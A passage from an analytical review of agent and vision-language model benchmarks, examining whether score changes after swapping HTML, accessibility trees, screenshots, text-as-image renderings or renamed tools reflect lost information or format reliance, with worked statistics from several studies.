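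A mismatch matters only if a task depends on what differs. The second study by Enomoto and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. They collected successful runs by three models and had each agent report which pieces of HTML were relevant to its action at each step. They then deleted those pieces and tried the step again, which on WorkArena meant running the agent from that step to the end of the task. If the agent failed twice, they searched for the smallest group of pieces whose removal still caused an error, which they call a minimal failure set. They found 59 sets on WorkArena, averaging 1.93 pieces each, and 42 on WebLinx, averaging 1.50.

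They then checked how many sets would lose a piece if a format dropped all content of one type. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Type of content | Sets affected on WorkArena (of 59) | Sets affected on WebLinx (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 18 | 25 |
| Value of a field | 13 | 3 |
| Class name | 6 | 3 |

On WorkArena, another 10 sets included an element's id attribute, and 3 included the mark that shows which menu option is selected. On WebLinx, 7 sets included a link target, which a screenshot normally doesn't show.

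These counts are too high as estimates of lost tasks because each set is minimal, so deleting only part of it doesn't trigger the failure. Suppose a page gives an order's status both as text and as a field value, and the agent fails only when both are gone. A format that drops field values counts as damaging the set, even though the agent could still read the text. However, the search could only find pieces that the agents had reported as relevant, which could make the counts too low.

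Second, what an agent needed in HTML may not be task information. Six WorkArena sets included class names, which developers mostly use to attach styles. People regularly do this kind of work from the screen without seeing class names. In HTML, a class name may be the only sign of something that the screen shows as a colour or a border. An agent given a screenshot instead would lose the class name but could see the colour, so it's not clear that the swap removes anything the agent needs.

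### Crossing content with serialization

The April study by Enomoto and colleagues has the best test so far of whether a difference between two formats comes from their content. When HTML replaced the accessibility tree on WorkArena's 330 tasks, GPT-5.1's score rose from 55.8% to 73.3%, while gpt-oss-20b got worse. But the swap changed the syntax as well as the content, because the harness wrote the tree as indented text and the HTML with XML-style tags. If GPT-5.1 had seen more tagged text in training, it might have gained from the tags rather than the content.

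To check this, Enomoto and colleagues wrote both kinds of content in both ways. This crossed design has four conditions, so comparing two that differ only in content, or only in how the content is written, isolates the effect of that difference. The results for the two open models illustrate this.

| Model | Tree, indented | Tree, XML | HTML, indented | HTML, XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7% | 50.0% | 26.7% | 38.8% |
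| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 27.6% |

Both models did worse with HTML than with the accessibility tree, whether the content was formatted with tags or indentation. Both also did better with tags than with indentation for either kind of content. So serialization matters, but it can't explain why these models did worse with HTML. The original comparison understated that gap because only the HTML had tags.

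For GPT-5.1, HTML with tags scored 13.3 points higher than the tree with tags, which puts the tagged tree at 60.0%. The 17.5-point gain therefore splits into two steps:

indented tree → tagged tree: 60.0 − 55.8 = 4.2 points

tagged tree → tagged HTML: 73.3 − 60.0 = 13.3 points

On this route, about three-quarters of the gain comes with the change of content. The split is quite different for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the larger reasoning budget. Its score rose from 45.5% with the indented tree to 56.7% with tagged HTML, a gain of 11.2 points. It scored 48.2% with indented HTML, so the change of content added 2.7 points and the tags added the other 8.5.

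The calculation for GPT-5.1 changes the style first and the content second, while the one for Gemini does the reverse, so the two results don't establish that GPT-5.1 benefited from the extra content and Gemini mostly from the tags. The order can matter a lot, as gpt-oss-20b shows. If the style changes first, tags add 1.8 points and HTML content subtracts 20.6. If the content changes first, HTML content subtracts 31.6 points and tags add 12.8. The total loss is 18.8 points in either order.

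The routes differ because content and style interact. Tags helped both open models far more with long HTML than with short trees, perhaps because closing tags make it easier to track where an element ends in a very long page. With such an interaction, there is no single correct share for content and for style, so the study should report all four scores.

Some of these differences are also small. On 330 tasks, a gain of 2.7 points is 9 tasks and a gain of 4.2 points is 14. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 3.9 points, though it may be smaller here because every condition used the same tasks. Enomoto and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit from HTML whichever way it is written. The evidence for this is good for GPT-5.1 with tags, where the gain is 44 tasks, but weak for Gemini with indentation.

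### What could explain the remaining 13 points

Even with the style held constant, HTML differs from the tree in length as well as content, and is more than eight times as long. Extra length usually makes a page harder to read, so it probably isn't what helped GPT-5.1, and may have offset part of the benefit. For the weaker models, though, length is an obvious possible explanation for their results.

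HTML also has a different vocabulary from a tree written with XML tags, which still uses the names of accessibility roles. HTML uses the tags and attributes of ordinary web pages, and *Beyond Pixels* points out that language models train on vast amounts of it. GPT-5.1 may therefore be more familiar with HTML. If so, part of the 13 points would come from that familiarity, which is close to what a reliance metric should detect, and would not be evidence that the tree lacked anything.

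Enomoto and colleagues base their preferred explanation, layout, on a count of actions that the browser rejected, grouped by error message. "Intercepted" clicks, where another element covered the target, were rarer with HTML for every model they compared. The drop was larger for the stronger models, which may have used the z-index. This fits the inventory, since accessibility trees tend to lose information about overlap.

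It remains a hypothesis, as they acknowledge, because they didn't run an ablation, which would mean deleting only the z-index from the HTML and checking whether intercepted clicks return. Without that test, other explanations also fit the results. For gpt-oss-20b, intercepted clicks may have become rarer only because more of its actions named elements that weren't on the page, and so failed before they could reach a covered button.

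GPT-5.1's net gain of 58 tasks came mainly from filtering lists (29 more tasks out of 60), sorting lists (22 out of 60) and reading charts on dashboards (10 out of 40). On forms, it completed 6 fewer tasks out of 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gains were even more concentrated, with 39 of its 48 additional successes in filtering. These gains look more like the result of the tree leaving specific information out of specific pages than of a general fluency in HTML, which should help with every kind of page, including forms.

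The charts are perhaps the best case. Most of the weaker models also gained there, even though HTML hurt them overall. The larger gpt-oss model solved 9 more dashboard tasks with HTML while losing 20 tasks on service orders. Long input is as much of a burden on a dashboard as anywhere else, so the HTML probably contained chart data that the tree lacked. (The same breakdown has errors for at least two Qwen models. For the larger one it implies a loss of 111 service-order tasks, when the benchmark has only 90.)

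Reasoning effort also changed the result. With low effort, GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points from HTML, half of what it gained with high effort. Gemini gained 6.0 points with a small reasoning budget and 11.2 with a large one. The formats contained the same facts in each case, so how much the agent got out of them depended on how long it could reason.

Some models solved fewer tasks after the swap to HTML, even though it added information. A program could probably build at least a rough version of the tree from the HTML and its styles, so the best attainable success with HTML should be no lower. Nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's drop of 62 tasks must therefore have come from trouble reading the format. A researcher who tested only that model might have concluded that HTML lacks something the tree has, while testing only GPT-5.1 might have led to the opposite conclusion with equal confidence. The second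 conclusion would have been closer to the truth, but partly by luck.

### When the swap also changes the actions

Enomoto and colleagues kept the actions the same in all of these comparisons. Swapping an accessibility tree for plain screenshots usually changes the actions too, which makes the information loss harder to estimate.

Results from other agents can at least put an upper limit on the effect of information loss. Gemini 3 Flash solves 85.4% of the tasks from plain screenshots, according to Component-Bench's *Model Comparison* web page. Luck aside, at least that share of the tasks must be possible with those observations and actions, so information loss and action limits together can't have lowered the best attainable success by more than 14.6 points. At least 19 points of GPT-5 mini's 34-point drop on the same swap must therefore have another cause, such as poor aim or a habit of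 reading structured text.

The averages on the same page are less useful because they cover different sets of models. The average is 81.3% with the tree and 60.2% with screenshots, a gap of 21 points, but the screenshot average includes UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which ran only with screenshots and solved 12.6%. Among the six models that ran with both, the screenshot average is 68.2% and the gap is about 13 points.

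Changing the actions available to an agent can also change which facts it needs for a task. An agent that works from screenshots with a mouse needs to know where the "Save" button is. If it is restricted to the keyboard, it instead needs to know which control has the focus and how many presses of the Tab key will reach the button. The screen often marks the current focus, but it doesn't show the order in which Tab moves through the controls. An accessibility tree also marks the focus, and it usually lists the controls in roughly that order. Swapping the tree for a screenshot may therefore lose nothing a mouse agent needs for this task, but it loses the order that a keyboard agent needs. The keyboard agent can recover the order by pressing Tab and looking again, which takes extra steps. If success drops after the restriction, the cause could be missing facts, a longer path to the same goal,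 or an agent that never learned to navigate by keyboard.

Terminal applications avoid much of this problem because their designers expect people to use the keyboard. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 tasks in 15 such applications and showed them plain, semantic or image versions of the screen. People and agents both used only the keyboard. Hu and colleagues also checked by hand that each application provides enough information to complete its tasks and that every task can be completed. Most format swaps lack such a check, although this one covers the application as a person sees it, not each converted version separately.

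Agents and people had similar overall success rates but often completed different tasks. Hu and colleagues found only a weak match between the tasks each completed in all five combinations of observation and model they tried. Agents can likewise complete different tasks with two formats even when their total success rates are similar.

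## Do text and image versions of the same content give the same results?

Most tested models score lower when they get the same content as an image instead of text. The gap ranges from nothing to more than 60 points, depending on the model, the font and how the prompt asks for the answer.

Screenshots and accessibility trees contain different facts, so researchers comparing text and image inputs have built matched pairs, in which both versions come from one source. The experiments below use such pairs to test vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models answer single questions with fixed answers, so the available actions stay the same.

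### Building a matched pair

Researchers can build a text-image pair by drawing the exact words of a written question on a blank image. They can also start from a symbolic notation, such as a string that lists the pieces on a chessboard, and give the model either the string or a picture that standard software draws from it.

Text rendered as an image is easier to check against the original, because both versions should contain the same characters. But *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that such pairs test little beyond character recognition. A chess diagram and the same position written as a string of letters differ more deeply, much as a screenshot differs from a tree. Researchers who use such pairs have to show that the picture contains everything in the notation.

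Replacing words with pictures of what they name is more likely to change the meaning. If a photo of a terrier replaces the word "dog" in an instruction, a reader may take it to mean a dog, a terrier or a pet, and a word like "unless" can't be shown in a photo at all. A drop in success could then come from the change in meaning rather than from the change in format, so such a test doesn't belong with the matched ones.

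To confirm that a text and its image version match, researchers need to check that the image is legible at the size the model receives and that someone who sees only the image can write out the original text. If that person can't, the image may be missing information, or they may just be a poor reader. A low average error rate isn't enough to show that the versions match, since one misread digit can change the answer to a maths problem.

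*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) partly checked whether its images preserved the original text. It rendered its questions as images with LaTeX, a typesetting program that handles formulas and code. A vision-language model then compared each image with the original text and scored it from 0 to 2, and people examined every image that scored below 2. In a trial on 200 images, the model's scores matched human scores 75% of the time, and most of the wrong scores were too strict. Errors in that direction are safer because they only send good images to people for review. But the model had the original text, so it could confirm words that it might not have been able to read from the image alone.

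### One notation, two versions

Tang and colleagues used four subjects that have a standard notation and a standard picture:

- chess positions, as a string or a board
- molecules, as a string called SMILES or a structural diagram
- tunes, as letters in ABC notation or as sheet music
- networks, as a table of connections or a drawing of dots and lines

Each subject has four tasks of 200 multiple-choice questions, 3,200 in all. The 21 models answered from the notation, the picture, and both together, always with a prompt to think step by step. These are the percentages of correct answers for three models. Guessing would give 25%.

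| Subject | GPT-5, notation | GPT-5, picture | Claude 4.1 Opus, notation | Claude 4.1 Opus, picture | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, notation | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
| Networks | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 64.7 | 41.4 |
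| All | 80.4 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 47.5 |

Claude scored 97.4% on the network questions using the table of connections alone, so the table has enough information to answer nearly all of them. GPT-5 scored 79.1% from the same tables, so most of its errors must come from the model rather than from missing information. When given both the table and the drawing, GPT-5 scored 99.9%.

The drawings have no such guarantee, since no model scored above 69.9% on them. Some errors were clearly misreadings. For example, gemma-3-12b counted four routes between two dots when there were two, because it included lines that weren't there. But a drawing can also be ambiguous, since a line that passes behind a third dot can look like two lines that meet there.

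I would put least weight on the music gap. The tunes have 24 to 48 bars, and each tune's sheet music has to fit in a 600 by 600 pixel image. If a tune takes twelve rows, each row is only 50 pixels high, including the space around it. No model scored above 40.9% from the sheet music. Tang and colleagues found that changing the resolution made little difference, but they tested this on chessboards. Until people have been tested on the same images, we can't rule out that information loss explains part of GPT-5's 46-point gap.

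Text with the same content as an image can also be harder for a model to read. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly counted 11 carbon atoms in a molecule from its diagram, but counted only 7 from its SMILES string. Tang and colleagues attribute the error to tokenization, which joined several carbon symbols into one token.

They tested a similar explanation in chess by splitting the strings so that each piece had its own token. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the new tokens were clearer but unfamiliar, and that these two effects cancelled out. If so, the score combines an effect of extraction difficulty with an opposite effect of format reliance. The tokens may also have mattered little in the first place.

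Tang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 gave the same answer to both versions of a question 62.7% of the time. Two unrelated models with GPT-5's scores on the two versions would agree about 53% of the time by chance, and the gap between those scores limits agreement to 83%. GPT-5's agreement is therefore nearer to chance than to that limit. Some of its agreement above chance probably comes from easy questions that almost any model would get right in either form.

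### What a chessboard can't show

The chess pairs have a small, known mismatch. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) has six fields. The first lists the pieces, the second gives the side to move, and the next two record which castling moves are still allowed and whether a pawn can be captured en passant. The last two are counters.

Castling moves the king two squares towards a rook, and is allowed only if neither piece has moved. En passant lets a pawn capture a neighbouring enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, as if it had advanced one. Both rules depend on earlier moves, and a picture of the board shows only where the pieces are now.

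Suppose White has a king on e1, a rook on h1 and a pawn on e5, and Black has a king on e8 and a pawn on d5. It is White's turn. These two FEN strings describe that board:

`4k3/8/8/3pP3/8/8/8/4K2R w K d6 0 30`

`4k3/8/8/3pP3/8/8/8/4K2R w - - 0 30`

In the top string, the K means White may still castle on the king's side, and d6 means Black's pawn has just jumped from d7 to d5. In the bottom string, the king or rook has already moved, and Black's pawn moved from d6 to d5 in a single step.

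Both strings allow White the same 15 legal moves: five with the king, nine with the rook and one with the pawn. The top string also allows White to castle or capture on d6, for a total of 17. The two pictures are identical, so nobody could tell from the picture whether those two extra moves are legal.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that it affects performance "in only a very small minority of cases", but they give no count. Their claim is believable given the design of the tasks. The task most exposed to the mismatch asks which of four moves is legal. If the right answer is to castle, the other three moves are visibly illegal, so a perfect reader of the picture can find the answer by elimination. The picture lacks necessary information only if a wrong option is a castling or en passant move that looks legal but isn't. If 4 of the task's 200 questions had such an option,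 a perfect reader would have to guess between two moves on each and would get about 2 wrong, which would lower its score on that task by 1 percentage point.

The missing fields matter even less in the other chess tasks. One asks which piece attacks two others at once, which doesn't depend on castling or en passant. Another asks for the best of four legal moves, so the models don't have to work out which moves are legal. At least 12 of the 21 models did better at chess from the picture than from the text, so the missing fields can't have lowered their scores much.

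A plain board also doesn't show whose turn it is. Tang and colleagues turned the board around when it was Black's turn, so their images do show this, but only to a reader who knows the convention.

### The same question in pixels

VISTA-Bench has 1,500 questions from four existing benchmarks, 1,000 with a picture, such as a photo or diagram, and 500 without. It presents each question both as text and as an image of text. Nothing else changes between the two conditions, so the model gets any accompanying picture in both.

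| Model | Text-only questions, as text | Text-only questions, as an image | Gap | Gap on all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 89.4% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2% | 70.2% | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.0% | 62.4% | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.2% | 57.6% | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| NEO-9B | 69.2% | 28.6% | 40.6 | 31.0 |

Gemini's score barely dropped, so few of the images can have been illegible. Most of GPT-5.2's 13-point drop must therefore have another cause.

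Across 18 models they call representative, Liu and colleagues report an average gap of 15.2 points on the text-only questions and 10.5 points on those with pictures. Across all 30 models in their main results, the averages work out to about 12 and 9 points, a smaller difference in the same direction.

Their explanation is that the context in a picture helps a model recover from misread words. That is plausible, but the text-only questions come from a different benchmark and may just be longer or harder to guess.

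The averages also depend on the fonts. Liu and colleagues deliberately varied the type. Of the 1,500 questions, 479 are in a font that imitates handwriting, and more than a third are in 9-point type, which is about nine pixels high at the benchmark's resolution. This is a fair test of whether models cope with awkward text, but the averages aren't an estimate of results on an ordinary web page.

For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, font size accounts for most of the gap between text and image scores. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, the model scored 76.0% from text. From images of text in Arial, it scored 68.5% with 16-point type and 74.3% with 48-point type, so larger type cut the gap from 7.5 percentage points to 1.7.

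The gaps of individual models are also less stable than they appear in the table. On all 1,500 questions, InternVL3.5-8B has a larger gap than Qwen3-VL-8B (9.1 points against 6.8), which Liu and colleagues link to Qwen's better text recognition. But Qwen had the larger gap on their subset of 1,000 questions (8.1 against 4.6) and on 500 questions (11.8 against 3.8). Because the order reverses as the sample grows, this comparison is weak support for any explanation of why the models differ.

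### Did the model fail to read or fail to reason?

A model that answers wrongly from an image may have misread the words, or it may have read them correctly but reasoned badly. To tell which happened, researchers convert the image to text with optical character recognition (OCR) and give the model that text. If the model then answers correctly, the image contained the words and the model could reason about them.

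Liu and colleagues ran their images through separate OCR programs and gave the extracted text to the same models. With the best program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, compared with 59.1% on the original text. InternVL3.5-8B's score rose from 50.2% to 56.9%, compared with 59.3%. OCR therefore closed about half of the gap between image and text scores for Qwen3-VL-8B and about three-quarters for InternVL3.5-8B. With Tesseract, an older program, the models scored only 33.2% and 35.4%, far below their scores when given the images directly.

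Even with the better program, 2 to 3 points of the gap remain. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models treat text in pixels differently from ordinary text, apart from any trouble recognizing it. I don't think the experiment can show that. In the OCR condition the model receives the question as ordinary text, so how it handles a question in pixels can't explain the remaining gap. Transcription errors, or lost structure in formulas and code, are likelier causes.

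In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had the models do their own transcription. They tested seven models on seven benchmarks under five input conditions. The gaps between text and image results were largest on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level maths word problems.

| What the model receives on GSM8K | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as text | 93.6% | 78.0% | 95.8% |
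| Everything in one image | 30.7% | 42.5% | 96.5% |
| The problem as an image, the instruction as text | 39.6% | 49.5% | 85.1% |
| The same, with a request to transcribe and then solve in one reply | 18.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| The image to transcribe, then its own transcript to solve in a second call | 94.8% | 87.9% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when maths problems were shown as images instead of text, but it recovered the full loss when it transcribed each problem before solving it. It could read the text and do the maths, so the drop came from doing both at once.

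A low score in the two-call condition may only mean that the transcription procedure added errors, not that the model couldn't read the image. GPT-5.2 did worst in this condition, even though it scored 96.5% from the image and so could read the problems.

When InternVL3-8B had to transcribe and solve in one reply, it also scored zero on a multiple-choice science test. Random guessing would get about a quarter right, so the model must have failed to give answers in a form that the scoring program could find. That condition probably measures whether a model can follow a two-part instruction rather than how well it reads or reasons.

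Some of the text scores are suspect too. InternVL3.5-8B scored 64.0% on MMLU from text but 80.8% from its own transcripts of images of that text. A transcript can't contain more information about the question than the original, so the gain must come from something else, such as the prompt or the form of the answer. Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of GSM8K from text but 55.1% from its own transcripts. When the text baseline is this fragile, the gap between text and image scores is hard to interpret.

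### Shorter answers

Sun and colleagues argue that images make models skip their reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged 618 characters when it received text and 32 when it received an image. One problem asked how fast a hiker must walk the last 6 miles of a trail to reach a certain average speed. The model worked through the times and distances and correctly answered 6 miles per hour when the problem was text, but just answered 12 when it was an image.

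Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type, with help from GPT-5.2. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares for wrong facts and faulty logic hardly changed. This fits their account, since written steps help catch arithmetic errors. But the classification is rough. Human coders and GPT-5.2 agreed on 75% of a sample, and Sun and colleagues say wrong facts and faulty logic were the hardest to tell apart.

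Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They collected correct solutions that Qwen3-VL-8B had written from text and trained the model to produce each one from an image of the same problem, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. On GSM8K, its score on the image versions rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to the 94.1% it scored on text after the same training. The unchanged part must already have been passing on nearly all the information needed to solve the problems.

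When they trained only the image-processing part instead, the score still rose to 85.3%, so the results don't show that the fault lies in one part of the model. Sun and colleagues describe their evidence for the reasoning account as not fully causal.

### Where the studies disagree

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to weak reading, while Sun and colleagues attribute it mainly to missing reasoning. Differences in their prompts may explain much of this disagreement. VISTA-Bench's standard prompt asks for a single letter, so a model that follows it writes out no reasoning in either condition, and the benchmark can't detect a loss of written reasoning. GSM8K problems take several steps, so accuracy can fall much further when a model stops writing them out. On MMLU, where Sun and colleagues also asked for just a letter, Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 7 points.

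Missing reasoning can't be the only cause, though. Tang and colleagues asked models to think step by step about every picture, and the models still reported lines that weren't there.

The studies' results also differ for InternVL3.5-8B. Sun and colleagues call it the most robust of their seven models because it lost under 2 points on MMLU and nothing on GSM8K. On VISTA-Bench's text-only questions, which come from MMLU, it lost 13.6 points. VISTA-Bench's small and handwritten type probably explains part of the difference. The text baselines explain another part, because the model scored 71.2% from text on VISTA-Bench but 64.0% on Sun and colleagues' different selection of questions, and a lower text score leaves less room for a gap. If its 80.8% from transcripts is closer to what it can do with text, it wasn't robust to images in either study.

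On QASPER, which asks questions about real scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from the papers' text and 77.3% from images of their pages. Sun and colleagues think models benefit here from training on many real documents. But the page images also include figures and tables, which the text version leaves out. Sun and colleagues say they removed the questions that depend on these, yet a note in their appendix describes the same scores as coming from those questions.

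As a control, Sun and colleagues rendered only the text of the papers as images, and the score was 70.5%. About 19 points of the 25-point difference therefore appeared without any figures, so missing content can explain at most the other 7 or so. For the Wikipedia questions, they used screenshots of pages whose wording had changed since the text version, so those pairs don't have the same content.

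### What a gap means once the content matches

If both versions contain the same information, a lower score on the image version means that the image provides less usable information to that model. Other models may not have this problem, as Gemini's results on VISTA-Bench show.

For Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, the gap most likely comes from a habit. The model had probably learned to give short answers to images, which would be a form of format reliance. It could already read the problems and solve them, and a few hours of training taught it to do both together.

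However, a gap that closes with training was not necessarily caused by earlier training. People get better at reading bad handwriting with practice, even though bad handwriting is hard for everyone. Training can also fix problems that have nothing to do with images. When Sun and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B on images of GSM8K problems, its score on MMLU questions shown as images rose by 34 points, but its score on the text versions also rose by 15 points. A researcher who looked only at the image scores would have credited the whole gain to better use of images.

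## Does renaming tools or rewriting a harness change how hard the task is?

Renaming every tool doesn't change what the tools do, so if their descriptions are kept, the best attainable success normally stays the same. But new names can make a task harder or easier even for agents that never trained on the old ones, so a drop in success after renaming doesn't by itself show that an agent relied on the old names. Rewriting a whole harness is riskier because it often also removes hints or history.

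### What a name adds to a description

A tool schema describes a tool to the model, usually with a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters, the values the model has to supply. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models on single calls to tools with such schemas. Two of its tools, calculate_route and estimate_travel_time, both take a starting point, a destination and a mode of travel as their parameters. One request asks for the metro route from a hotel to an expo, not just the travel time.

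Suppose that researchers make the same kind of edit to both tools. These invented edits run from the mildest to the most damaging.

| Invented edit | What still tells the tools apart | Best attainable success |
|---|---|---|
| Names with the same meaning, such as plan_journey | Names and descriptions | Unchanged |
| Meaningless names, such as z1, with the descriptions kept | Descriptions | Unchanged |
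| Meaningless names and vague descriptions, such as "handles trips" | Perhaps nothing | May fall |
| Meaningless names and no descriptions | Nothing, until the agent sees a result | Falls, unless the agent can try both |
| No parameter for the mode of travel | Names and descriptions | Falls on requests that specify the metro |

Giving tools meaningless names doesn't change the best attainable success, but it makes more work for the agent. It has to learn from the description what z1 does and remember it, whereas a name like calculate_route is itself a reminder. This extra work is extraction difficulty, and it may make a weak model fail regardless of its training.

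### How PIPE renames tools

PIPE, the renaming test by Gu and colleagues, covers 16 environments, six from the AgentBench benchmark and ten from the AgentGym benchmark. Each environment has its own actions and a set of tasks, such as household chores or online shopping. One version of the test replaces every action name with a synonym, so "go to" becomes "navigate to". The other replaces each name with a meaningless symbol such as z1. A program between the agent and the environment puts the new names into the prompt and the observations, and translates the agent's calls back. If the agent uses an old name, the program returns an error.

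For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on recorded runs that used the old names, and tested each one before and after fine-tuning. The versions without fine-tuning are the reference agents. If the new names make the tasks harder for all agents, these versions should get worse too.

The transcripts contain the most direct evidence of reliance. In AgentGym's online shop, a trained agent kept calling click after the action was renamed press. The environment returned a message that click was invalid and press should be used, but the agent's next action was another click. Missing information can't explain this mistake, because the message gave the right name. In SciWorld, a simulated science lab with 26 actions, the trained copy of Gemma3-4B made about 13 calls per task to old names when the new names were synonyms, compared with 0.15 for the untrained copy.

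### Subtracting the untrained agent's drop

Researchers can estimate how much of a drop comes from training by subtracting the untrained agent's drop from the trained agent's. Economists call this a difference in differences.

AgentGym's version of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, has 200 tasks. The trained Qwen3-14B solved 55% of them with the old names, 44% with synonyms and 36% with symbols, for an average of 40% with new names. The untrained copy solved 50.5% with the old names and an average of 47% with new ones.

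drop of the trained copy: 55 − 40 = 15

drop of the untrained copy: 50.5 − 47 = 3.5

difference in differences: 15 − 3.5 = 11.5

Measuring the effect of training gives the same figure. Training added 4.5 points with the old names and took away 7 with the new ones, so anyone planning to use the new names would have done better with the untrained model.

To interpret the 11.5 points as reliance, one has to assume that the trained copy would otherwise have lost the same 3.5 points as the untrained one. This requires new names that are equally hard for both copies apart from the trained copy's habits, and an untrained copy with no dependence of its own on the old names. Chance also has to be a minor factor, and here it might not be. If all six scores came from independent runs, the standard error of the result would be about 6 points, so 11.5 is a little under two standard errors. (The real uncertainty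 may be smaller, since every score uses the same tasks.)

The other three models make the case much stronger.

| Model on ALFWorld | Untrained, old names | Change with new names | Trained, old names | Change with new names | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 | −3.5 | 55 | −15 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | +3.5 | 51 | −14 | 17.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | +3.5 | 46 | −23.75 | 27.25 |
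| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | −1.5 | 30.5 | −23 | 21.5 |

All four estimates have the same sign, and two of the untrained copies improved with the new names. In this environment, general difficulty explains little of the trained copies' drop in performance.

Training doesn't have this effect everywhere. Gu and colleagues think agents rely on names when they have to learn many actions from few examples. The trained agents lost 21 to 31 points on SciWorld, which has 26 actions, but only 4 to 8.5 on TextCraft, a crafting game with three. But AgentBench's WebShop has just two actions, and agents trained on AgentBench runs do worst there, so the number of actions can't be the whole explanation. The length of training also matters. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the data, its gap between old and new names on database tasks first widened and then narrowed. On SciWorld, the gap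 persisted through the end of training.

### When the starting scores differ

Qwen3-14B is a good example because its two copies start within 5 points of each other. Gemma3-4B's copies are much further apart, which can change the conclusion, as in its results on AgentGym's WebShop.

| Gemma3-4B on WebShop | Old names | New names, average | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
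| Untrained | 28.3 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 51% |
| Trained | 85.8 | 62.8 | 23.0 | 27% |

The trained copy lost 8.5 points more than the untrained one, which suggests reliance. But if we use the same four scores to calculate each copy's loss as a percentage of its original score, the trained copy lost about half as much, which suggests that training made it more robust.

The fair scale depends on how the new names cause failures. Shares are the fair comparison if the names make an agent fail a certain fraction of the tasks it could otherwise solve, and points are fair if the names break a fixed set of tasks that both copies used to solve. Researchers can't tell which case is closer to the truth without results for individual tasks.

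It helps to compare the copies only on tasks that both solve with the old names. Some of those successes will be luck, though, and an agent would fail those tasks on a second attempt even with the same names. Researchers therefore need to run each copy twice with the old names and subtract the failures on the second run from the failures with the new names.

### When the reference agent has habits too

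"Untrained" means only that Gu and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model on these runs. The model was still pretrained on a huge amount of text in which some of the old names are common.

In SQLGym, agents answer questions by writing database queries in SQL. PIPE changes only the label at the start of a code block, from "sql" to "query" or "Z". Programmers commonly use the "sql" label on the web. When the required label was "Z", the untrained Qwen3-8B still wrote "sql" 0.81 times per task, and its score fell from 14.5% to 2.5%. The trained copy wrote "sql" nearly ten times per task, but its score fell only from 12% to 8.5%.

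The call counts suggest that the trained copy still depended on the old label, although the difference in differences of −8.5 points makes it look as if training had removed that dependence. The reference agent had the same habit and its score dropped more, so subtracting its drop hid the habit in the trained copy. How much the habit lowers an agent's score also depends on whether the agent recovers. GPT-4o mini wrote the old label once per task, but its score fell only from 14% to 13.5%, presumably because it corrected itself after the error message.

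### Does renaming leave the difficulty unchanged?

Gu and colleagues argue that PIPE doesn't make tasks harder in general, because the untrained agents' scores change little and in both directions. That is fair for most environments, but an average near zero can also come from large effects that cancel out.

BabyAI has agents follow instructions in a small grid world. When symbols replaced the action names, the untrained Qwen3-8B's score rose from 46.8 to 71.1, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.8 to 65.2. Renaming made the task easier for these models, perhaps because short symbols are easier to copy exactly than phrases such as "toggle and go through". Averaged over both sets of new names, the trained Qwen3-8B improved by 2 points and the untrained copy by 17.8. The difference in differences therefore attributes 15.8 points of reliance to the trained copy, even though its average score did not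 fall. Part of this gap probably arose because the trained copy started near 80 and had less room to improve.

AgentBench's WebShop has the largest effect in the other direction. Its scores measure how well the purchased product matches the request.

| Model on AgentBench's WebShop | Old names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
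| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-13B, trained on AgentBench runs | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

GPT-5 mini counts as untrained, yet with symbols it failed about as badly as the trained agent. GPT-3.5 scored 50.5 with the same symbols, so the prompt still contained what an agent needs to shop, and the symbols weren't too hard for models in general. That leaves a problem particular to GPT-5 mini, which may depend on meaningful names or may have written its calls in a form the program couldn't read.

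On AgentGym's version of the shop, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of new name. Gu and colleagues counted no calls to the old names, so habit seems an unlikely cause of the drop. Researchers who tested only one agent could easily mistake this kind of failure for reliance.

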